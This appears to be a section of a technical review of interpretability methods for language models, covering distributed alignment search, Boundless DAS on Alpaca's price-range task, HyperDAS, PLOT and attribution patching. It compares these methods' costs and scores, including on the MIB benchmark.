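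An earlier, stronger hardness result is less relevant to language models. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) showed that finding the neurons vital to a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be much harder than NP. But their proof relies on circuits that are hard to simulate, whereas a language model computes each next token in one pass through its layers. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts poor scaling among the "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" of mechanistic analysis. The hardness theorems are compatible with that view because they don't establish how hard trained networks are to analyse.

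### Circuits with provable guarantees

Most methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used neural network verification, which can prove a statement about every point in a continuous region. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gave both the same input, and used a verifier to try to prove that their outputs stayed within a set tolerance throughout a small region around each test image. They removed a component only if the verifier could still prove this without it. For comparison, they ran the same removal procedure with checks on sampled inputs.

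| Task | Components in the network | Time with sampling | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s |

Every verified circuit held up, and on average these circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. But finding them took thousands of times longer, on networks with at most 72 components (neurons in the digit network, image filters in the others). Alpaca's attention heads alone number 1,024. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

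*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also studies vision models, and its guarantee concerns the stability of the discovery process. The method leaves out components whose place in the circuit is unstable. The circuit for "African crocodile" keeps a neuron for teeth and drops one for birds, and across the paper's experiments the certified circuits have up to 80% fewer components than the baselines. Stability makes a circuit depend less on accidents of the discovery process, but it is a different property from agreement with the network on every input.

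Somani verified circuits directly in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. The model's two tasks were choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. The circuits had three and six connections. The proofs covered agreement with a short reference program, the necessity of each connection, and stability under small disturbances of the final activation.

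The same approach did not work on an ordinary model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Somani first removed the normalisation steps from a specially trained variant, replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs, and adjusted only the parameters attached to those programs. A quotation-mark circuit with three connections then passed every check on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The proof applies to this rebuilt model on those prompts. For brackets, which need the same algorithm with different symbols, small circuits extracted from the model were repeatedly almost right on new prompts, and the only circuit that was exactly right kept all 144 attention heads.

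## Learning the size of the subspace: the Alpaca experiment

Boundless DAS learns both the rotation and the number of dimensions in the subspace. Wu and colleagues used it to test four algorithms on Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA that a Stanford group fine-tuned to follow instructions. The group did not fine-tune it for the task in this experiment.

### How the search learns the size

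DAS assigns a variable to the first *k* coordinates of the rotated vector. The rotation can put any *k* directions first, so the size of the subspace depends on a single number, the position of the boundary between the coordinates that the swap replaces and those it leaves unchanged.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a sharp boundary. Moving it from 300.2 to 300.3 has no effect, and moving it past the next whole number adds an entire coordinate at once, so there is never a slope to follow. Boundless DAS therefore blurs the boundary, giving coordinate *i* a weight between 0 and 1:

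$$m_i=\sigma\Big(\frac{i-\ell}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{u-i}{\beta}\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of the variable's block of coordinates, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first factor is close to 1 well above $\ell$ and the second is close to 1 well below $u$, so the weight is high only inside the block. The temperature $\beta$ controls how blurred the ends of the block are. The first variable's block starts at 0, and a second variable's block starts where the first one ends.

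With these weights, the swap becomes a mixture of the base and source activations:

$$h_b'=R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\circ R\,h_b+m\circ R\,h_s\big]$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary DAS swap. With two variables, each has its own weights and can have its own source.

Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as in DAS, but adjusts the rotation and the boundaries together. The temperature falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. The table shows how this drop affects a block that runs from 0 to 300.

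| Temperature | Coordinate 200 | Coordinate 290 | Coordinate 310 | Coordinate 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 50, a small shift in the boundary slightly changes the weights of hundreds of coordinates, so the gradient shows whether a larger or smaller block would give better predictions. But a weight of 0.55 blends a coordinate's values from two runs, whereas a true interchange intervention replaces one value with the other. Lowering the temperature gradually removes the blending. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues set every weight to exactly 0 or 1, so the reported IIA is based on true interchange interventions.

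### What the lower cost covers

One run now covers every subspace size, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reduction from $O(n\times m)$ to $O(m)$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the activation vector and $m$ is the number of variables.

This reduces the number of runs, but each run needs no less compute, because it still trains a full rotation matrix. Keeping that matrix orthogonal during training also requires storing several copies of it in memory. Wu and colleagues thought the method could still handle a model with 176 billion weights, whose rotation matrix would have 205 million entries.

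The saving also applies only within a site. Wu and colleagues still trained a separate rotation for every layer and token they tried, covering seven of the 32 layers and the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. One run took about an hour and a half on one GPU. The whole project used 16 GPUs for about two weeks, enough time for roughly 3,600 runs. Methods that also search over sites came later.

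### The price-tagging task

Alpaca had to say yes if an item cost between two amounts given in the prompt, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. The prompt then gave the item's price, such as 3.50 dollars. Prices ranged from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. The two bounds were always between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes when they were closer together or farther apart.

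Alpaca got about one answer in seven wrong, though Wu and colleagues call its 85% accuracy near-perfect in their introduction. All four candidate algorithms solve the task without error, so none can explain Alpaca's mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore expected only partial support even for a correct hypothesis.

They had trouble finding a suitable task. The model had to do it well, and it had to involve an intermediate step, which ruled out questions such as whether a price is above 2.50 dollars. They tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several open models with up to 30 billion weights, but the models available in early 2023 did few of these tasks well. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a similar price task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later model about the size of Alpaca,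 which got 96% right.

### Four ways to check a price

*Left Boundary*, the simplest candidate, stores whether the price is above the lower bound and checks the upper bound last. *Left and Right Boundary* stores both comparisons and answers yes if both are true. *Mid-point Distance* finds the middle of the bracket and answers yes if the price is within half a bracket's width of it; the experiment searched only for the mid-point. *Bracket Identity* stores the two bounds together as one variable and compares the price with them at the end.

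These algorithms always agree on ordinary questions, but their predictions for swaps differ. In an example from the paper, the base question is whether 1.50 is between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source question is whether 9.50 is between 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are no. The source price is above its lower bound, so swapping in the result of that comparison makes the lower-bound comparison true in the base. The base price is below its upper bound, so the predicted answer becomes yes. The table adds a second pair, in which the base question is whether 5.00 is between 2.50 and 7.50 and the source question is whether 0.50 is between 1.50 and 4.50.

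| Taken from the source | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | yes |
| whether the price is above the lower bound | yes | no |
| whether the price is below the upper bound | no | yes |
| the mid-point | no | yes |
| both bounds | no | no |

A subspace that encoded the price itself would also fail this test. Moving 9.50 into the first base prompt would make the model answer no, whereas moving the result of the lower-bound comparison should make it answer yes.

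The researchers chose these four candidates by hand, and many other algorithms would solve the task. For example, Huang and colleagues found signs that Llama-3 may answer no without checking the upper bound if the price fails the lower-bound check. *Left and Right Boundary* does not include this shortcut, so it could describe a model well and still leave out the order in which the model works.

### The scores

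For each candidate, Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 training pairs and tested the learned alignment on 1,000 others. They repeated each run with three random seeds and kept the best. The table gives the highest IIA across all layers and tokens, beside the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
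| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Taking the best of three seeds and dozens of sites inflates these scores. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 0.01, so this selection could add perhaps 0.03. That much inflation could explain much of the difference between 0.90 and 0.86, but not the gap between the two boundary algorithms and the others.

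The score of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap can sometimes put the model in a better state than the one it reached by itself. This is plausible, since the rotation is trained to produce the answer that an error-free algorithm would give.

The lower score for *Left and Right Boundary* is not evidence against it, because fitting two variables into one rotation is harder than fitting one, and both algorithms can be true of the same model. However, each test used a single source input, so the experiment never combined the lower-bound comparison from one source with the upper-bound comparison from another. That would have tested more strictly whether the two variables are separate.

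The low score for *Bracket Identity*, 0.72, means only that the search found no single vector, at or after the price, with a subspace that carries the whole bracket. The bracket comes before the price in the prompt, and the search began at the price. Replacing the initial vectors of all the bracket's tokens would amount to editing the prompt, and Alpaca would answer as if it had received the source's bracket, exactly as *Bracket Identity* predicts. The mid-point could also be stored earlier in the prompt, where Wu and colleagues did not look.

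### Where the comparisons appear

For the two boundary algorithms, scores were high around layer 10 at token 75, a step or two after the price, and again at the last token in later layers. They dropped suddenly at tokens 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca finishes the comparisons around token 75 and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer. For the other two algorithms, scores were more even across sites and showed no comparable pattern.

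A follow-up by Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023), *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, complicates the idea of a simple copy. They learned separate alignments for the lower-bound comparison at tokens 75 and 80 in layer 15. They then swapped in contradictory values, so that one token indicated a price above the lower bound and the other a price below it. The output followed token 75. If the answer had depended only on a copy at token 80, the output would have followed that token. They tested only this pair of tokens and warn that the result may not generalize.

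Late layers at the last token contain the finished answer, so high scores there could also come merely from moving the source's answer into the base run, which would often produce the output that the algorithm predicts. With the mix of pairs in the follow-up's code, moving the answer would score 0.65 for the lower-bound comparison in a model that made no mistakes. The best scores are far above this, and token 75 comes well before the answer.

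### Changing the prompt

An alignment with millions of adjustable numbers could fit quirks of one prompt, so Wu and colleagues tested the learned alignments in new settings without retraining them. They also tested *Left and Right Boundary* separately on questions that Alpaca answered correctly and on those it answered incorrectly. The last column below shows how strongly the scores across layers and tokens correlated with those in the main experiment, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

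| Test | Task accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed bracket, used for training | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| A new bracket | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentences before the prompt | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only questions answered correctly | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only questions answered incorrectly | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

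The new bracket is probably the most informative test. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for *Left Boundary* using only the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49, then applied it to the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51, which barely overlaps the first. If the subspace had encoded only whether a price was above 5.49, nearly every price inside the new bracket would have counted as too low. Instead, IIA stayed at the level of task accuracy, which suggests that the subspace encodes whether a price is above whichever lower bound the prompt gives.

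For the test with irrelevant text, GPT-4 wrote 20 short sentences, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights", to put before the instructions. These sentences also changed the price's position in the prompt. IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so the alignment didn't depend on the exact position.

Changing the output words had the same small effect on the best score, but it changed the pattern more. The largest drop was at the last token in the top layers. Excluding the top three layers at that token raises the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. At those sites, the learned subspace was apparently tied to the words "yes" and "no". Elsewhere, it worked with either pair of words, as one would expect if the comparison came before the choice of word.

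The IIA of 0.71 for incorrect answers is harder to interpret. It means that after the swap, Alpaca usually gave the answer that the algorithm predicted, even though its original answers were all wrong. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca may use the same internal mechanism on these questions and narrowly miss the right output. The correlation of 0.84 supports this, since broadly the same sites worked best. But they report no random-rotation score for this subset, and in a yes-or-no task, an intervention that disturbs a wrong answer will often make it right. The 0.71 is therefore weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it might seem.

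### Random rotations and a random model

Wu and colleagues tested how much of the score came from the learned directions by replacing them with random ones while keeping the learned subspace size. At layer 10 and token 75, the IIA for *Left and Right Boundary* fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so swapping an arbitrary part of the vector was not enough to reproduce the original score.

This control doesn't rule out overfitting, because a random rotation isn't trained. Wu and colleagues also trained alignments on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, much as Geiger and colleagues had done with small networks. The model got almost none of the questions right, yet some alignments scored as high as 69%, compared with 66% for always guessing the most common answer.

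The search had found directions that made the random model output "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and it could just as easily find directions for "dog" or "give". A randomly initialised model of this size evidently has enough accidental structure for training to exploit, and Wu and colleagues expected larger models to have more. Later experiments on random networks made this problem look more serious.

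In every transfer test, the random model's IIA fell to 0, while Alpaca's stayed between 0.83 and 0.95 when the bracket, the preceding text or the output words changed. IIA also fell to 0 when the learned alignment was applied to a second random model. These results are better evidence for the boundary comparisons than the original score of 0.90, although the random-model control covered only one layer.

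The Alpaca study was the first to find an algorithm of this kind in a general-purpose model with billions of weights, but every prompt asked whether a price was between two bounds. Success on such comparisons may not carry over to other tasks, including other kinds of arithmetic. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables, DAS did better than the alternatives, but no method gave more than weak evidence for a variable that stores the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

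### How many dimensions a comparison needs

Wu and colleagues examined the subspace sizes learned in 100 runs. In the successful runs, each variable occupied 5–10% of the vector, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. IIA rose early in training and stayed stable while the block shrank, so the discarded dimensions had contributed little. In the unsuccessful runs, the boundary shrank to zero.

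In principle, a yes-or-no variable needs only one dimension. A subspace with several hundred dimensions has room for other information, such as the price and the lower bound, and a later layer could still compute the comparison from these. In BERT, a further search inside a word relation's subspace had found representations of the words themselves. Wu and colleagues didn't report such a search for Alpaca, so the contents of the subspace are less certain than its effect on the answer.

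The learned size also depends on the training objective. The paper's objective contains only the cross-entropy penalty, which does not directly favor a smaller subspace. *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a code tutorial for the method, adds the boundary's position to the penalty, so the smaller of two subspaces that predict equally well has the lower penalty. On one site, layer 15 and token 80, this version reached an IIA of 0.96 for *Left Boundary*, with task accuracy of 0.92. If the original runs used the same term, the figure of 5–10% partly reflects the weight given to that term.

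The figures are quite different for other models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied Boundless DAS with a size penalty to Pythia, a family of language models, on a task that required copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The learned subspace had about 29 dimensions (5.7% of the vector) in the model with 70 million weights and about 12 (0.6%) in the model with 1.4 billion.

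Many later studies went back to choosing the size by hand. Huang and colleagues tried powers of two, and *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared 16, 22 and 32 dimensions. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used 1,024 dimensions in total and repeated one experiment with 256, 512 and 2,048. The same hypothesis ranked first at all four sizes. When the ranking is this stable, a few DAS runs at fixed sizes identify the best hypothesis about as well as a learned boundary does.

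## The cost of finding the right layer and token

Boundless DAS still needs a separate run for each layer and token, so covering an 80-token prompt in Alpaca would take 2,560 runs. Researchers usually avoid most of these runs by guessing where the variable is. Two later methods replace part of the guesswork with a search.

### Choosing sites by hand

A tokenizer may split "Vienna" so that its last token is "nna". A language model processes tokens from left to right, so "nna" is the first position whose vector can depend on the whole name. Researchers who want to know where a model stores a fact about Vienna therefore often search only at that token, once per layer. In a model with 32 layers, this leaves 32 sites to search, however long the prompt is.

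For most tasks, the baseline searches in *MIB* covered the last token of the prompt and one token specific to the task. The task-specific token was the second number in an addition, the city's name in a question about a city, or the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Because prompts differ in length, someone has to write a rule for each task that finds the hand-picked token in every prompt.

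These choices are reasonable, but they assume something about where the model stores a fact. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyperDAS* that the last-token rule does not hold for all names. If a model stores a fact one token earlier, or spreads it over two tokens, the search may miss it at all 32 sites.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Facts about the same entity make a demanding test because a model may store many of them in one vector. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The task is to find, for each attribute, a subspace that carries only that attribute.

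Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the continent subspace should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the base prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as French. The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that give the targeted attribute its value from the source. The *Iso* score (for isolation) is the share that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about a different attribute. The *Disentangle* score is their average:

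$$\mathrm{Disentangle}=\tfrac12\,(\mathrm{Cause}+\mathrm{Iso})$$

A swap that did nothing would score 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, so a method needs a Disentangle score above 50 to improve on doing nothing. Replacing the whole vector at the last token of the name scored only about 40 on Llama-2-7B, because it changed all the attributes together. DAS scored 56.5 on entities that were not in the training data.

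DAS trains only for Cause, and intervening on its continent subspace also changed a city's time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty for disturbing other attributes. It scored 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompts, but still could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that these attributes are linked in the model itself.

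The choice of layer mattered greatly. Multi-task DAS reached a fairly high Cause score for "country" by layer 8, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. Huang and colleagues searched every layer, but only at the last token of the name, which they list as a limitation.

They also reduced the computation needed for each run by learning only the directions inside the subspace. For 128 dimensions, this means learning about half a million matrix entries, compared with 16.8 million for the full rotation.

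### A second network that picks the tokens

HyperDAS uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that sets the parameters of another computation. For each pair of prompts, the hypernetwork sets the parameters of the swap. It is an eight-layer transformer and works at one layer of the language model.

1. It reads a description of the concept in plain English, such as "the country of a city". Its attention also draws on the vectors that the language model computes for the base and source prompts. The result is a single vector that represents the concept.
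2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also scores the option of leaving each base token alone. It turns these scores into weights between 0 and 1.
3. It uses the concept vector to build a subspace.
4. It swaps that subspace between the paired tokens, and the rest of the language model runs as usual.

The weights serve the same purpose as the blurred boundary in Boundless DAS. During training, the replacement for base token *b* is a mixture:

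$$\tilde h_b=g_{b,0}\,h_b+\sum_c g_{b,c}\,h_c$$

Here $h_b$ is the base token's vector, $h_c$ is the vector of source token *c*, and $g_{b,0}$ is the weight for leaving the base token unchanged. For the final test, Sun and colleagues keep a pairing only if it has the highest weight for both of its tokens. They set the weights of the pairings they keep to 1 and all others to 0.

To build the subspace, the hypernetwork starts from a set of 128 perpendicular directions that all concepts share, and reflects them with the matrix

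$$H=I-\frac{2\,vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}$$

The vector $v$ comes from the concept vector. The reflection $H$ preserves angles, so the directions remain perpendicular. For example, with two neurons and $v=(1,-1)$, $H$ swaps the axes, so a subspace along the first neuron becomes one along the second. The hypernetwork can thus give each concept its own subspace by producing one vector, without learning a separate rotation for each concept.

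Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS on the RAVEL data with Llama3-8B as the target model. The table compares HyperDAS with multi-task DAS, which always used the last token of the name.

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS: Cause / Iso | HyperDAS: Cause / Iso |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
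| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 |
| Average Disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 |

Most of the gain comes from cities and verbs. For laureates and occupations, HyperDAS was no better at changing the targeted attribute. These figures come from five hypernetworks, one for each entity type. A single hypernetwork for all five averaged 80.7.

Each method's scores come from its best layer between 10 and 15, so HyperDAS removes the search over tokens but not over layers. In one pass through the training data about which country a city is in, HyperDAS used 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS at one fixed token. Trying three tokens with multi-task DAS would therefore take more computation than HyperDAS.

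The memory comparison depends on how multi-task DAS is trained. Llama3-8B itself takes 16 GB. HyperDAS adds 52 GB in total, while multi-task DAS adds 4.1 GB per attribute. For 23 attributes, Sun and colleagues count 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110 GB for multi-task DAS trained on all the attributes at once. Training multi-task DAS on one attribute after another would need only about 20 GB at a time.

### Does the search find information or add it?

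HyperDAS can select different tokens and directions for each pair of prompts, so it is much more flexible than a single learned rotation. Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful tool could inject new information that steers the model to the expected answer, and so reveal little about how the model represents the concept.

Sun and colleagues found that the hypernetwork could get a perfect Iso score without isolating the targeted attribute. Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", and the targeted attribute is latitude. The answer should stay the same. If the hypernetwork can detect that the prompt asks for a country, it can get a perfect score by skipping the swap, even if latitude and country share one subspace. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute, and everything after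 it, from the hypernetwork.

They also added a penalty for pairing one source token with several base tokens, and compared three strengths of it. All three versions scored about 94 when the swap could blend tokens. With no penalty, the hypernetwork copied one source token into most of the base prompt. With too strong a penalty, it mixed many vectors together. Both of these versions failed when the test required one-to-one pairs, so the score of 94 did not show whether the search had found a definite location.

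If a site stores a variable, we should be able to both read and write the variable there. Sun and colleagues tested a symmetric version of HyperDAS that encourages choosing the same tokens for reading and writing. It averaged 76.9, barely more than multi-task DAS. When they trained one symmetric hypernetwork for all entity types, the average fell to 54.8 and Cause was between 2 and 22, which means the interventions had close to no effect.

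The version with the best scores has no such constraint. For cities with three-token names, it read from the last token of the source name at least 95% of the time, but most often wrote to the second-last token of the base name. Perhaps the last token then picks up the change through attention. The higher score is good evidence that these swaps change the right attribute, but weaker evidence of where the model stores it.

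The same doubt applies at layer 29, where HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as code. Models were not previously known to store attributes in such punctuation, so this could be a discovery or a side effect of the search. Training HyperDAS on a model with random weights, as Wu and colleagues did with their method in the Alpaca study, would help to distinguish these explanations.

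### Matching sites by their effects

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) looks for promising sites before training any rotation. A variable such as "W equals X" and a vector of activations are too different to compare directly, but swapping either one affects the network's output. PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport) records these effects over many pairs of inputs. The resulting list of output changes is an *effect signature*.

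The hand-built equality network from the introduction is small enough to illustrate this. The first four pairs below come from the introduction's table, and the fifth has base (1, 1, 2, 2) and source (2, 1, 3, 3). An entry of −1 means the swap changes the answer from yes to no, +1 means the reverse, and 0 means no change. The last two columns give the squared distance from each signature to the signatures of P and Q.

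| Swapped | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Distance to P | Distance to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P in the algorithm | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Q in the algorithm | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| $h_4$ | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the variables are the origins, the neurons are the destinations, and the cost is the distance between signatures. Each variable holds half of the goods, and each neuron must receive a quarter. The best plan sends P to $h_1$ and $h_2$, and Q to $h_3$ and $h_4$. Its distances add up to 7, compared with 9 for the next best plan. The best plan is also the correct alignment, even though neither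 $h_1$ nor $h_2$ matches P well by itself.

However, $h_3$ never affected the output on these pairs. It was matched to Q only because every neuron had to be matched to something. In a large model, most sites are irrelevant to the variable, so requiring every site to have a match can ruin the result. When Chang and colleagues matched two variables to the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the standard method chose layer 6 for one of them in all five runs, and swapping that layer never gave the predicted answer. Unbalanced optimal transport, a relaxed version that can leave sites unmatched, chose layer 17 or 19, where swapping the whole layer's vector gave the predicted answer in 69–78% of tests.

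PLOT searches from coarse to fine. It first treats each layer's whole vector as one site, tests the best-matched layers on separate pairs, and keeps the most accurate. It then divides that layer into smaller sites, which can be blocks of neurons or groups of principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). Finally, it combines the best of these sites into one swap and tunes its strength. At high strengths, the swap can push activations past their source values, so it is no longer strictly an interchange intervention. Alternatively, PLOT can stop after choosing the layer and let DAS learn the subspace there.

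### A multiple-choice task with two variables

Chang and colleagues took their language-model task, multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), from *MIB*. A typical prompt includes the fact that a banana is yellow, a question about what color a banana is, and four options: A. red, B. blue, C. yellow, D. green. The high-level causal model first finds the *answer position*, here the third, and then looks up the letter there to get the *answer token*, C.

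To separate the two variables, the source prompt changes both the order and the letters of the options. Suppose it lists H. green, T. yellow, P. red, X. blue, and the second option is correct. Swapping in the answer position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base prompt. Swapping in the answer token should make it answer T, which isn't an option in the base prompt.

### How long the searches took

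Chang and colleagues ran full DAS on Gemma-2-2B at every layer, with ten subspace sizes for each of the two variables, for a total of 520 rotations. PLOT-guided DAS needed only 20 because PLOT had already chosen one layer for each variable. They also tested two small networks, one trained for hierarchical equality and a recurrent one that adds two four-bit numbers one digit at a time. The variables in the recurrent network were its three internal carries. The table gives run times and average IIA.

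| Task | Full DAS | PLOT-guided DAS | PLOT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 184 s, 0.997 | not tested | 3.9 s, 0.993 |
| Binary addition | 54.7 s, 0.991 | 15.2 s, 0.991 | 20.4 s, 0.936 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2-2B | 509.6 min, 0.896 | 25.3 min, 0.875 | 67.5 min, 0.861 |

On MCQA, guidance from PLOT made DAS about 20 times faster and lowered IIA by 0.021. Almost all of the drop was in the answer position, where IIA fell from 0.922 to 0.881. This may be because the coarse stage swaps whole vectors, so it can miss a layer where the vector also encodes other variables.

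The speed-up was 20 times with 26 layers and 3.6 times with the four time steps of the addition network. Each is close to the number of sites in the search, as expected if training rotations takes up most of the time. PLOT alone was slower than PLOT-guided DAS on both tasks because it tested a large grid of settings, up to 1,120 for each MCQA variable.

Optimal transport may matter less than the coarse-to-fine search. On MCQA, Chang and colleagues also matched variables to sites by directly measuring each site's IIA. This scored 0.853 in 24 minutes, while standard PLOT on blocks of neurons scored 0.833 in 49 minutes. With another type of effect signature, PLOT scored 0.862 in 41 minutes. A simpler method, which learns a mask over principal components, scored 0.857 in 15 minutes.

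These times don't show how running time grows with model size. Full DAS took longer on the equality network than on the addition network, although both ran on the same laptop and have 16 units per site. One reason is that the equality search trained 96 rotations for up to 1,000 passes through the data, while the addition search trained 60 for at most 100. The MCQA search ran on data-center GPUs and used only 200 pairs for fitting. The IIA figures aren't directly comparable either, because the MCQA tests used only pairs in which the variable changes, while the other two tasks also included pairs in which it stays the same.

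The MCQA search covered only the last token of the prompt. At the same speed, full DAS at every token of an 80-token prompt would take about 28 days. PLOT's coarse stage needs 5,200 swaps to cover 26 layers with 200 pairs at one token, and would need 416,000 to cover all 80 tokens. The swaps need no training, so a search of that size is probably feasible, but Chang and colleagues did not test one on a language model. HyperDAS chooses tokens within a layer and PLOT chose layers at a fixed token, so neither experiment searched over both at once.

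### Gradient shortcuts in circuit finding

Researchers have a similar problem when they look for circuits, the connections between a model's components that matter for a task. Exact patching tests one connection at a time by replacing its signal with the value from another prompt, running the model, and recording the change in output. Alpaca's 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks have more than half a million connections from earlier to later components, so testing them all on a single pair of prompts would take more than half a million forward passes.

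Attribution patching estimates all of these changes from a gradient:

$$\Delta L\approx(e_s-e_b)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e=e_b}$$

Here $e_b$ and $e_s$ are the signal's values on the base and source prompts, and $L$ measures the output, for example how strongly the model favors one answer over another. One backward pass gives the slope of $L$ with respect to every connection's signal, so Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass.

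The formula assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values, which can be badly wrong. Suppose $L=\max(0,e-1)$, with $e_b=0$ and $e_s=3$. The true change is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this kind of underestimate as a known failure of the method. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.8. This requires one forward and one backward pass per point. *RelP* (2025) instead changes the rules for passing importance backward through the network, aiming to match exact patching more closely.

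On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, on two of three tasks, the estimates recovered known circuits better than a search based on exact patching did. A rough ranking is evidently enough to discard most of the connections. Syed and colleagues recommend filtering with the gradient first and then using exact patching on what remains, which is the same coarse-to-fine idea as in PLOT.

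*MIB* compared these methods on larger models. Its score measures how much the circuits a method finds differ in behavior from the full model, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. Besides MCQA, the table includes indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

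| Method | Passes per pair of prompts | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | one forward per connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Single gradient | two forward, one backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | about five forward and five backward | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Surprisingly, the approximations beat exact patching on Qwen-2.5. The comparison is not quite fair, because exact patching was so slow that it was run on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, and removing many connections together can have a different effect. *MIB* has no exact patching results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, because running it would have taken more than a week.

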